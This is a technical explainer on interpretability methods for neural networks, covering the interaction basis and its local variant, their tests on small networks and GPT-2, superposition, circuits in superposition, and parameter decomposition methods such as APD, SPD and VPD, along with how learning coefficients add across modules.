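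The whitening is necessary because a single rotation usually can't make both matrices diagonal. After step 2 the Gram matrix of the activations is the identity, which no further rotation can change, so step 3 can rotate the coordinates to make M̃ diagonal. In the final coordinates, the output has the same average sensitivity to every coordinate, so the size of a coordinate measures its effect on the output.

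### A layer with one useful direction

Take a layer with three neurons whose activations average zero and are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 16, 9 and 0. The third neuron never fires. The network's single output is

f₁ + f₂ + 5f₃

Ranking the neurons by variance would put the first at the top, while ranking them by how sensitive the output is to each would put the third at the top, even though it does nothing.

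Step 1 drops the third neuron. Step 2 replaces the other two activations with a = f₁/4 and b = f₂/3, so the output is 4a + 3b. The matrix M̃ then has the rows (16, 12) and (12, 9). Its eigenvalues are 25, for the direction (0.8, 0.6), and 0, for the direction (0.6, −0.8). The coordinate 0.6a − 0.8b has a variance of 1 but no effect on the output, so step 3 drops it. Step 4 multiplies the remaining coordinate by 5, which gives

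5(0.8a + 0.6b) = 4a + 3b = f₁ + f₂

The interaction basis reduces three neurons to the one quantity that the rest of the network uses. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method based only on variance, would keep two coordinates.

### Invariance under linear changes

Suppose we replace a layer's activations f with Rf, where R is any invertible matrix, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. The interaction basis stays the same, apart from the signs of the coordinates, as long as the nonzero entries of Λ are all different.

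This is because the whitened coordinates before and after the change are linear functions of each other, so some matrix Q maps the old ones to the new ones. Both sets have the identity as their Gram matrix, so Q must be a rotation or a reflection. M̃ therefore becomes QM̃Qᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors are the old ones multiplied by Q, so the rotation in step 3 cancels Q.

In the example, we could multiply the first neuron's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten. The activation's variance would rise from 16 to 1,600, which would change the result of PCA. After whitening, however, the output would still be 4a + 3b.

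M alone would not give an invariant basis. According to *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), an invertible change of coordinates preserves the rank of a similar matrix, and so the number of directions with no effect, but not its eigenvalues. To compare the effects of different directions, we need a measure of length that changes with the coordinates. In tests on the language model Pythia-410M, calculations agreed to numerical precision when they carried this measure along, but not when they reset it after each change. The interaction basis uses the activations' Gram matrix as the measure.

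The basis also stays the same when free weights change. Weights that act on an unused direction affect M only in directions that step 1 drops. Moving the activations along a direction with no effect doesn't change the remaining coordinates. In the example, adding a quantity to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ doesn't change f₁ + f₂. This is exact if the rest of the network is linear. Otherwise, moving the activations may change the Jacobians and therefore the basis.

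If two entries of Λ are equal, the basis is not unique. In the earlier linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs, M̃ is a multiple of the identity if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Step 3 can then return either the two separate paths or any mixture of them. If the variances are instead 4 and 1, the basis recovers the separate paths. Nearly equal entries are also a problem in practice. With variances of 1.01 and 1, a sampling error of 0.01 in the average product of the inputs, which is typical for 10,000 data points, turns the basis by about 32 degrees.

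### Synchronised neurons

Mixing neurons that always fire together is also a linear change of a layer's activations, at least on the data, so it leaves the basis unchanged. But the algorithm doesn't look for such neurons or use the freedom they provide to remove interactions.

For example, the synchronised pair from the previous section has preactivations x + 0.5 and x − 0.5. If each neuron feeds its own output with a weight of 1, the coordinates of the interaction basis are 1.35x + 0.20 and 0.41x − 0.68 when the neurons fire. Both depend on the input x and on the constant, so all four interactions remain, whereas using x and 1 as the coordinates leaves only two.

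### Deep linear networks

In a network without nonlinear operations, the interaction basis gives the simplest possible description. The output y is a linear function of the whitened activations of any layer, y = Bf̃. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix B as PSV, where P and V are rotations and S is diagonal. This means that B rotates its input, stretches it along the axes and rotates it again. Then

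M̃ = BᵀB = VᵀS²V

so Λ = S², and the final coordinates are f̂ = SVf̃ = Pᵀy. The rotation P depends only on the outputs, because their Gram matrix is PS²Pᵀ. The coordinates are therefore the same in every layer. Each one connects to exactly one coordinate in the next layer, with a weight of 1, and to no others.

For example, suppose every layer has ten neurons and the network's output depends on five independent combinations of its inputs. Each layer then has five coordinates in the interaction basis, and five connections between neighbouring layers replace the original 100 weights.

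This is an SVD of each weight matrix after whitening, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe it simply as an SVD of each weight matrix. Because of the whitening, the basis depends on the data as well as the weights, which affects the modules it can reveal. If the two inputs of the copying network have equal variance and a correlation of 0.1, the basis consists of their sum and their difference. The network still has two separate paths in this basis, but neither is one of the original modules.

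For nonlinear networks, Bushnaq and colleagues hope that the basis disentangles the interactions between layers as far as possible, but they don't know whether it does.

### Averaging activations and Jacobians separately

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the basis from an approximation to the Hessian of the behavioural loss. For two weights in the same layer, the exact Hessian entry is proportional to a product of activations times a product of Jacobian entries, averaged over all inputs. They average the two products separately and then multiply the averages, which would be exact if the two products were uncorrelated. They also set the entries for weights in different layers to zero.

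Both approximations come from *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015), which used them to speed up training. Martens and Grosse call separate averaging "a major approximation" that probably never becomes exact under realistic conditions, but it captured the coarse structure of the matrix in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

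Separate averaging never produces a false flat direction, because linearly dependent activations or Jacobians make the exact Hessian flat too. But it can miss flat directions and misjudge the importance of the others. Suppose an activation and a Jacobian entry are both 1 on the same 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. The exact average of the product of their squares is 0.01, but multiplying the separate averages gives 0.0001. The basis therefore gives too little weight to rare features that matter whenever they occur. If the activation and the Jacobian entry were nonzero on different inputs, the exact value would be 0, but the approximation would still be 0.0001.

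Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared the sources of error in approximate Hessians for small networks trained on handwritten digits. They measured error by how well the inverse of the approximate Hessian undid the exact one. Separate averaging caused 93 percent of the total error at depth 1 and 85 percent at depth 8. At depth 8, about two thirds of the error from separate averaging came from curvatures of the wrong size, and the rest from wrong directions. For the interaction basis, wrong sizes would mainly distort the order of the coordinates, while wrong directions would change the coordinates themselves.

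The evidence is less direct in larger models. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) reports a ratio that would equal 1 if activations and gradients were independent. The ratio ranged from 0.35 to 1.11 in a vision transformer.

Even when averages are exact, a direction that is flat on average may be steep for a few data points. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) notes this problem, and uses the same factored approximation to sort the weights of language models by curvature. It finds that arithmetic uses weight components more like those for memorised sequences than those for other text. A basis that ranks directions by their average effect could therefore place directions needed for some abilities near the bottom, along with noise.

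### Flat directions that span several layers

Setting the Hessian entries between layers to zero assumes that each flat direction lies within a single layer. This is false for the chain of two weights with the loss (ca − 1)². Its only flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other, and the Hessian loses this direction when the entries between layers are set to zero. The interaction basis still handles this case, because rescaling the activation between the two weights is one of the linear changes that leave the basis unchanged. Other compensating changes, such as those Zhao and colleagues construct, alter the activations nonlinearly, and the invariance proof doesn't cover them.

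Martens and Grosse found that treating layers separately gives a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good one of its inverse. The flattest directions contribute most to the inverse, so this suggests that they lie mostly within single layers. But including the links between neighbouring layers made the approximation of the inverse significantly better, so some of these directions probably span two layers. Ignoring the links between layers may also matter more in deeper networks. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, it caused 7 percent of the error at depth 1 and 13 percent at depth 8.

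### No more features than dimensions

The interaction basis can't have more coordinates than the layer has neurons, so if a layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, the features can't all have their own coordinates. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart, all equally frequent and equally important to the output. Both Gram matrices are then multiples of the identity, so the choice of basis is arbitrary. Since the axes are at right angles, at most one of the three features can lie along an axis.

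The researchers knew about this limitation. When Apollo Research announced the work, it said they wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a bet that didn't depend on the same assumptions as other research in the field.

A commenter on the announcement raised a different concern, that gradients can miss important effects. If a softmax is saturated, meaning one option has almost all the probability, small changes to its inputs have almost no effect, but large changes could have one. One of the researchers replied that evaluating gradients along a path from a baseline, instead of at a single point, had given qualitatively similar results.

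### The local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant for practical use, the local interaction basis (LIB). LIB replaces the derivatives of the final output in M with the derivatives of the next layer's coordinates. These coordinates must already be known, so the algorithm works backwards from the principal components of the final layer, which it does not whiten, and finds each earlier layer's basis from the one after it.

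Although each step uses only the next layer, information about the output still reaches the early layers. A direction that affects only unused parts of the next layer has no effect on that layer's coordinates, so the algorithm drops it. The two versions give the same coordinates in deep linear networks but can differ in nonlinear ones. Suppose an activation a affects an activation b in the next layer on half of the inputs, and b affects the output only on the other half. The original version drops a because it never affects the output, but LIB keeps it because a affects b and b affects the output.

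LIB is meant to make the interactions between neighbouring layers as sparse as possible. For a single data point, the SVD of the Jacobian gives the sparsest interactions. LIB applies the SVD to the stacked Jacobians of all data points, and the researchers call the resulting basis a guess at the best one for the whole dataset.

They chose LIB mainly because it takes less computation. The two versions gave similar results. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, they counted how many interactions they had to keep to preserve the network's accuracy. The original version needed 131 across the attention layer and 82 across the layer after it, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

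Even LIB takes a lot of computation for language models, because an activation at one position in a text can affect activations at many later positions. To avoid computing the effect for every pair of positions, the researchers sum the later activations with random plus and minus signs and differentiate the total. This gives the right matrix on average, and the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 85 million parameters by their count, this step took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

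LIB also subtracts each activation's mean before step 1 and keeps the constant as a separate coordinate. By default, it treats a variance as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, far below any loss cutoff that would be useful for comparing networks. Directions with a weak effect therefore stay in the basis, near the end of the ordering, and researchers have to decide which to ignore.

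## Tests of the interaction basis on trained networks

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local interaction basis (LIB) on small networks trained on two simple tasks and on two language models. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't account for how the rest of a network uses a layer's activations. LIB had some advantages over PCA on the small networks. On the language models, it gave slightly sparser interactions at best, and its coordinates were no easier to interpret. They also searched the language models for modules and found none.

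### How the tests worked

The tests treat a network as a graph whose nodes are the coordinates of each layer. A link between two nodes in neighbouring layers represents the effect of one on the other. The researchers measured this effect with integrated gradients, a method that multiplies a coordinate's value by its average derivative along a straight path from zero to the actual activations.

For example, suppose a coordinate z affects the next layer through min(z, 1), and z is 3. The derivative at 3 is zero, even though z affects the output. On the path from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full change in the output. The strength of a link is the root mean square of this product over the data.

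To see how many links a network needs, the researchers removed the weakest ones until performance fell below a threshold. Removing the link from node a to node b means recomputing b with a held at its average, while all other nodes still receive the actual value of a. The count of needed links can be too high if some weak links matter more than stronger ones. The procedure also puts the network in states that never occur in normal use.

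The search for modules should ideally look for groups with few mediating nodes between them, but this takes too much computation. The researchers used links instead, and gave each link of strength E the weight

log(E/ε)

where ε is the strength of the weakest link that the network needs. This adapts the logarithmic rule for connections between modules. A link 100 times as strong as ε counts twice as much as a link ten times as strong.

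The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in a graph, then searches for the division with the highest modularity score. This score compares the weight of the links inside modules with what we would expect if the links were random. In its standard form, the score is zero when the whole network is treated as one module. It can therefore favor dividing the network, which the original criterion did not.

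### Addition modulo 113

The researchers trained five one-layer transformers, each from a different random starting point, to add two numbers modulo 113. All five reached perfect accuracy. Networks that learn this task use trigonometric functions of a few frequencies, so each coordinate of a good basis should track one frequency, and the modules should separate the frequencies.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out useless directions. The researchers inspected the first 25 coordinates between the attention layer and the MLP (the fully connected layers after it). Across the five networks, they counted about 14 PCA coordinates that had incoming links but no outgoing ones, compared with three for LIB. (Their list of the PCA coordinates has 15 entries, six of them from one network.) They counted by eye and call the measure rough. LIB orders coordinates by their effect on the next layer, so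 this result mainly confirms that the calculation works as intended.

PCA also kept many useless directions in the last layer before the output. The researchers consider this failure trivial in a sense, since one could apply PCA after the final linear step instead.

LIB's coordinates were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. The researchers took the ten most important coordinates in each layer and counted those in which a single trigonometric term explained more than 90 percent of the variance. The total was 74 for LIB and 68 for PCA, but excluding one network changes the totals to 61 and 63. One possible reason is that LIB's axes are poorly determined when two frequencies have similar variance and similar effects on the next layer.

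The results for sparsity were mixed. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer links than PCA to keep 99.9 percent accuracy in all five networks, which would happen about once in 32 times if neither basis had an advantage. Across the MLP, LIB needed fewer links in three networks and more in two.

In one network, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the researchers had picked this network as the simplest of the five and had tuned a setting that controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the search does not work reliably. They had expected different frequencies to interact little, so the poor results are more likely due to the basis or the search than to a lack of modules.

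### Classifying small images

The second task used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The researchers trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The networks classified 46.6 to 48.4 percent of test images correctly. LIB needed fewer links than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. In the network they describe in detail, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Two layers of 60 coordinates have 3,600 possible links between them.

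This was a favourable test for LIB. In a purely linear network with ten outputs, LIB would need at most ten links between layers, and these networks were not much more accurate than a linear classifier, which gets about 41 percent of the images right.

LIB also found a direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. The researchers measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen image of the other. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

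The animal–vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along LIB's direction. The rest could have been noise or a second function, so the researchers replaced each input's coordinate along that direction with the average for its correct label, animal or vehicle. This raised the network's accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which suggests that most of the remaining variance was noise.

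The size of the gain supports this interpretation. The network distinguished animals from vehicles 88.2 percent of the time, and it chose the right class in roughly 54 percent of those cases (47.6/88.2). If the intervention corrected every confusion between animals and vehicles and changed nothing else, we would expect an accuracy of about 54 percent.

### Language models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The first four LIB coordinates in the middle of the model track a word's position in the text, which made them easy to interpret. One marks the first position, another grows steadily with position, and the other two oscillate. Position explained about 97 percent of their variance. PCA found much the same directions.

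Most of the other coordinates the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to text that did not fit this pattern. Another responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern explained the text that produced moderate values. PCA coordinates were about as hard to interpret, so accounting for the next layer had not helped.

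The graph of interactions was not much clearer. The researchers could explain the strong links from the position coordinates to the attention layers, since attention often depends on position. They could also explain the simple links across the normalisation layers, but the links across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret.

With either basis, 80 to 95 percent of the links in the attention and MLP layers could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1. This threshold is generous, because such a rise means the model gives the correct next token roughly 10 percent less probability. Even removing 95 percent leaves many links, about 29,000 of the 590,000 possible between two layers with 768 coordinates each. LIB needed slightly fewer links than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy.

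LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, where it needed fewer links than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. This model is much smaller than GPT-2, with 64 dimensions, but the researchers also used about 20 times as much text to compute the effects between layers. Either difference could explain the improvement. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more text, because even raising the share of removable links from 80 to 90 percent would not have made GPT-2 understandable.

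### What the failure counts against

The negative result counts against LIB as a way to understand language models, and against at least one of its assumptions. These include the assumptions that a layer has no more features than dimensions, that linear dependences are the main source of degeneracy, and that one can average activations and Jacobians separately. The experiments tested the assumptions together, so they do not show which failed.

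The failure to find modules in language models does not affect the addition theorem, which is proved for losses that split into independent parts, without using LIB. The experiments also do not test the argument that modular networks are more degenerate, because they did not measure learning coefficients or compare modular with non-modular solutions. Language models may still have modules, since an unsuitable basis can hide them. But finding modules in a language model would have supported the argument about degeneracy, and the experiments did not provide that support.

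### Superposition and other explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition caused the failure, since a layer in superposition has more features than a basis has coordinates. This would also explain the dense interactions. Suppose a feature in GPT-2 small lies at equal angles to all 768 axes of the basis and affects another such feature in the next layer. That single interaction would appear as about 590,000 weak links between coordinates. If many such interactions overlapped, a search for modules would find little structure.

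The better results on the small networks fit this explanation, since those networks have simple tasks and may need few features. The result on TinyStories-1M fits it less well. That model has only 64 dimensions for a vocabulary of many words, so it presumably relies on superposition too, yet LIB did better on it than on GPT-2 small.

Separate averaging may be part of the same problem, because it underweights rare features and most features of language are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues had already suggested in their theory paper that avoiding this assumption might require an overcomplete basis, which has more directions than dimensions.

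A commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues suggested saturated softmaxes as a cause. A researcher replied that gradients averaged along a path had given similar results, but gave no figures, so saturated softmaxes may still have contributed. They added that two nodes always connected by a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, although that bit may matter a great deal.

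Another commenter saw a tension between superposition and degeneracy. Degeneracy suggests that a network's weights need fewer coordinates than it has parameters, while superposition means that its activations need more directions than it has neurons. The commenter thought both could be true only if the network had a rather special relationship to its data.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post from Apollo Research, gives one example where gradients help and another where they are not enough. In the first, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and later layers read only one direction in their activations. PCA on the activations does not single out this direction, but a commenter pointed out that PCA on the gradients does. In the second, a layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. If later layers read a separate direction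 for every function, there are twice as many important directions as a basis can contain.

Even an overcomplete set of features might not make every circuit look simple. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, a and b. One circuit reads a and b separately, while another reads a + b and a − b. With a and b as coordinates, the first circuit has two links and the second has four. With the sum and difference as coordinates, the first has four and the second has two. The post proposes decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), inspired directly by research on degeneracy, develops a method for this.

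### Later uses of the idea

Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to extend LIB to overcomplete bases, but no one appears to have published such an extension or repeated their tests. Other researchers have used parts of the approach.

Some researchers have pursued LIB's goal of sparse interactions using sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few learned features. Unlike LIB, they can learn more features than the activations have dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that features from sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than LIB's. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on a layer's inputs and outputs together, so that each output feature depends on few input features. The interactions were significantly sparser than with standard sparse autoencoders.

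*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses almost the same matrix as the original interaction basis, in a network that analyses particle-physics data. The matrix averages the squared effects of a layer's standardised activations on the output over 8,000 events, and its eigenvectors give directions ranked by their average effect. The paper keeps a direction only if it also appears in a separate part of the data. This check would also be useful for LIB, because sampling errors can rotate LIB's axes.

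In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) come closest to testing whether removing weak directions helps when features are overcomplete. In each of two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the strongest average effect on the final layer, then trained sparse autoencoders on what remained.

Unlike LIB, their method averages the derivatives before measuring their size, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. A direction with a derivative of +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean derivative of zero, although the mean square is 1. The method could therefore discard directions that LIB would keep.

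Discarding the weak directions improved the raw activations' performance on SAEBench, a set of tests, one of which measures how well a few features can identify a concept. With the new autoencoder that Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues designed, discarding these directions helped only slightly when they allowed very few features, and did not appear to help when they allowed more. They did not measure whether the features interact more sparsely, although sparser interaction was LIB's main purpose.

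## Modules that share weights

The addition theorem requires each module to have its own parameters, but a network can use the same weights to perform one computation for two tasks, or to perform many unrelated computations. In either case, dividing the parameters into blocks doesn't separate the modules, so some researchers look instead for components that sum to the weights.

### One set of weights for two tasks

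Suppose two tasks need the same computation, and a module with parameters w, loss K(w) and learning coefficient λ can perform it. If the network uses this module for both tasks, the total loss is K(w) + K(w) = 2K(w). Doubling a loss doesn't change how fast the low-loss volume shrinks, so the learning coefficient is still λ. If each task has its own copy of the module, with parameters u and v, the total loss is K(u) + K(v) and the learning coefficient is 2λ.

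A module with ten effective parameters contributes 5 to the learning coefficient λ if two tasks share it, and 10 if each task has its own copy. With a million data points, the Bayesian posterior favours sharing by odds of about 10³⁰ to one, up to a constant factor. The odds are lower if the network contains a spare copy that has to stay switched off, because keeping it off also constrains some weights. Even so, the preference for low λ can favour a network whose tasks depend on a common part over one that keeps them separate.

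Two tasks rarely need exactly the same weights. Suppose one task works best with a weight of a and the other with a weight of a + 0.01, and the loss is the sum of the two squared deviations. The best shared weight is halfway between, with a loss of 0.00005 and λ = 1/2. Separate weights reach a loss of zero but have λ = 1. If we ignore bounded terms, learning favors the shared weight up to about 117,000 data points.

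Tasks can also overlap in part. Let the first task have the loss w₁² + w₂² and the second the loss w₂² + w₃². Each has λ = 1, but their sum has λ = 3/2, because both tasks impose the same constraint on w₂. If both losses are sums of squares of linear expressions in the same parameters, then

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ − (number of independent constraints in common)/2

With no constraints in common, the coefficients add. With identical tasks, λ equals that of one task.

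### Storing features and computing with them

Unrelated computations can share parts of a network through superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the small network in which Chen and colleagues later found polygons. This network stores several features in two hidden values, so neither value belongs to a single feature. The weights are still easy to divide because each feature has its own.

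Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack T small networks (circuits) into one large network. If each circuit has n parameters and at most k circuits are active on any input, the large network needs about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The number of circuits it can hold therefore grows with its number of parameters, not its number of neurons.

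Their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise would have grown too fast. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects it with a different construction. Each circuit has d neurons per layer and the large network has D. The construction assigns every circuit neuron to S neurons of the large network, in such a way that no two circuit neurons have more than one of these in common. The weight matrix of a layer is then

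W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

where w_t is circuit t's own small weight matrix. U_t recovers the circuit's activations by averaging over the S neurons that represent each one, and E_t copies each result to S neurons in the next layer.

The averages are not exact, because active circuits also send signals to neurons that they share with inactive ones. In the next layer, some of this signal returns to the active circuits as noise. The construction limits the noise by assuming that an inactive circuit's ReLUs stay at zero under small disturbances. If z circuits are active at once, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l, counting from the second, is about

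√((l − 1)zT) × d/D

times the size of the signal. Keeping the error small in the worst case as well limits T to about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. Since D² is the number of weights in a layer and d² is the number in one circuit's layer, the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network. If the network only had to store features, the limit would grow exponentially with D.

For example, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer has room for 1,000 separate circuits of width 10. With 2,000 circuits, two of them active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 6 percent at the second layer and 19 percent at the tenth.

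Smaller networks benefit less. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights that rotate pairs of inputs. A commenter on the post reports that the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. Superposition requires T > D/d, so D must be more than 250 times d for the network to hold more circuits than it could without superposition.

### Why dividing the network fails

In the example with 2,000 circuits, suppose each circuit neuron uses ten neurons of the large network. Each neuron of the large network then belongs to 20 circuits on average. If we divide these neurons into groups, each group will contain parts of many circuits, and nearly every circuit will span many groups.

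Dividing the weights works better in this construction. The average weight belongs to 0.2 circuits, because a weight is part of a circuit only if both neurons it connects are. If the overlaps are random, about 18 percent of the weights are in use, and about a tenth of those belong to more than one circuit. With as many circuits as the overlap rule allows, this share rises to about 45 percent. In the 2024 construction, each circuit reads from its own random combination of all the inputs to a layer. Every weight into a neuron is therefore a sum of contributions from all the circuits that use the neuron, so no division of the weights can separate the circuits.

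It is unclear which case trained networks resemble. *Compressed Computation* (2025) states that constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference, but it describes dense circuits in a toy model of a logical task. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions preliminary training experiments in which circuits used few neurons only when the inputs contained noise. In some of those networks, two circuits used exactly the same neurons, possibly because squared error did little to penalize the overlap.

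### Components that sum to the weights

Parameter decomposition allows every weight to belong to several modules. It splits the vector of all the network's weights into a sum of components P₁ + … + P_C, each of which can involve any weight in any layer. Only a few components should be needed for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* derives the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from the principle that the best description is the shortest. For a given input, it counts the bits needed to say which components are active and how strongly:

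Σ over active components of (α × rank of the component + log₂ C)

The rank is summed over layers, α is the number of bits for one strength, and log₂ C bits identify the component. With 100 components of rank one and α = 8, an input that uses two of them takes 29 bits, while listing all 100 strengths would take 800 bits.

APD can't minimise this count directly, so it trains the components with three penalties. The first keeps their sum close to the original weights. The second penalises any difference between the original network's output and the output of a network built by adding up only the components with the largest effects on the output. APD estimates these effects using gradients. The third penalises components of high rank.

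The main test was a network with only 50 neurons that approximates x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD started with 130 components and found one for each of the 100 functions, though some also computed part of a second function. Removing half the components changed the output only slightly if the ones for the active inputs remained, but caused a large error if they didn't. The researchers called what the network does "compressed computation" because they suspected that it relied less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

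APD is closely related to degeneracy, because a component that an input doesn't need is a direction in which the weights can move without changing the output on that input. APD looks for directions that leave the output unchanged on some of the data, whereas λ depends on directions that leave it unchanged, or nearly unchanged, on all of the data.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start from the same idea but decompose gradients instead of weights. For each input, their method (L3D) measures the distance between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. The second output is necessary because the behavioural loss has zero gradient at the original weights. L3D learns a set of directions in parameter space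 such that, for any pair of inputs, a few of them approximately reproduce the gradient.

Circuits in the original toy model of superposition share neurons but not weights, so Chrisman and colleagues trained a similar network whose ten outputs are each a different weighted sum of its ten inputs, which forces the circuits for different inputs to share weights. L3D found one direction per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4 percent. The coefficients they read from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). On an attention block of a small language model, with 100 directions, the error was 40 percent, although many of the directions seemed to have a clear meaning.

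L3D uses gradients, which capture only first-order effects. It can therefore find directions in which the behavioural loss is flat to second order, but it can't distinguish a quartic direction from a completely free one, even though the two contribute differently to λ.

### Removing components in any combination

A decomposition can meet APD's first two aims without describing the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one invented component for each input in the data, which produces the right output on that input, and a last component that makes them all sum to the original weights. Every input then needs only one component, but the components form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

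To rule this out, the method must require that removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or in part, leaves the output unchanged. The lookup table fails this test because the components for other inputs interfere when they are left in.

For each input, parameter decomposition looks for unneeded components, which must be free directions that don't interact. In the earlier model with the output a + b − ab, for example, each parameter is a backup for the other, so a decomposition can't treat both as unneeded.

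Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), introduced in 2025, tests this requirement by removing random amounts of the components that should not be needed. It also takes less compute than APD. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, SPD uses rank-one pieces called subcomponents and trains a function to predict which of them an input needs, whereas APD kept a fixed number of components. SPD's developers tested it mainly on toy models, and others applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

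### A whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended SPD to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the subcomponents to withstand that removal. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because a rank-one matrix can still combine several unrelated mechanisms.

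Training started with 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use at the end. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each position in a text. Using only the needed subcomponents raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

The number of subcomponents in use doesn't seem to depend on how many are available. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use, by a different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A lookup table would have used more subcomponents as more became available.

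The subcomponents often span several parts of the architecture. Most subcomponents in the attention layers have weights in several heads. For instance, one pair of subcomponents makes several heads in the second layer attend to recent words, so dividing the model into heads would split this computation.

The decomposition is fragile under strong adversarial attack. A 20-step search for the most harmful removals produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, but a 160-step search produced 25, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. In one example, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict a closing bracket when all the others were removed, but the prediction failed completely when the search could choose how much of each of the others to restore. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because a search can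 exploit the noise that superposition leaves in unused circuits, but they would like the decomposition to be more robust than it is.

VPD does not show whether the model consists of modules in the sense of groups of parts that interact mostly with each other. The researchers call a network modular if different parts do different things on different inputs, and they assume networks are modular in this sense. They developed a way to group subcomponents that tend to be needed together, but rarely used it. Still, VPD found parts with recognisable functions in a language model, which the local interaction basis had largely failed to do.

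Different decompositions may also fit the same weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to narrow the choice by decomposing the activations together with the weights and tying each component to the features it reads or writes. They applied this method to the language model Qwen-3-8B. If the choice of decomposition is still partly arbitrary, any count of modules based on it is too.

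### Adding coefficients over components

Learning coefficients can still add when components share weights, if different inputs use different components. The behavioural loss is an average over inputs. Suppose that each input uses exactly one component, and that the parameters of the components, t₁, …, t_C, can together serve as coordinates for the weights. The loss is then

p₁K₁(t₁) + … + p_C K_C(t_C)

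where p_c is the share of inputs that use component c. This is a sum over independent blocks, so the addition theorem applies, even if every weight belongs to every component.

For example, let a network with two weights output w₁ + w₂ on half of its inputs and (w₁ − w₂)² on the other half, and let the correct output always be zero. The loss is

½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)⁴

With the sum and difference of the weights as coordinates, λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If we treat each weight as a block and freeze the other at zero, each block gives 1/2, and the total of 1 is too high.

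The components don't always have to be active separately. Two biases that add into the same output have λ = 1/2 together if both are active on every input, because one can cancel the other. But suppose each is active alone on 1 percent of inputs. The loss becomes

0.01b₁² + 0.01b₂² + 0.98(b₁ + b₂)²

This is within constant factors of b₁² + b₂², so λ = 1 and the coefficients add. The same argument works for any number of components if each is sometimes active alone and the loss on shared inputs is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on inputs where only one component is active. But the rare inputs affect the result only at small loss cutoffs. If the biases lie between −1 and 1, they can cancel each other at a loss of at most 0.02, so λ(ε) is still close to 1/2 at cutoffs well above 0.02.

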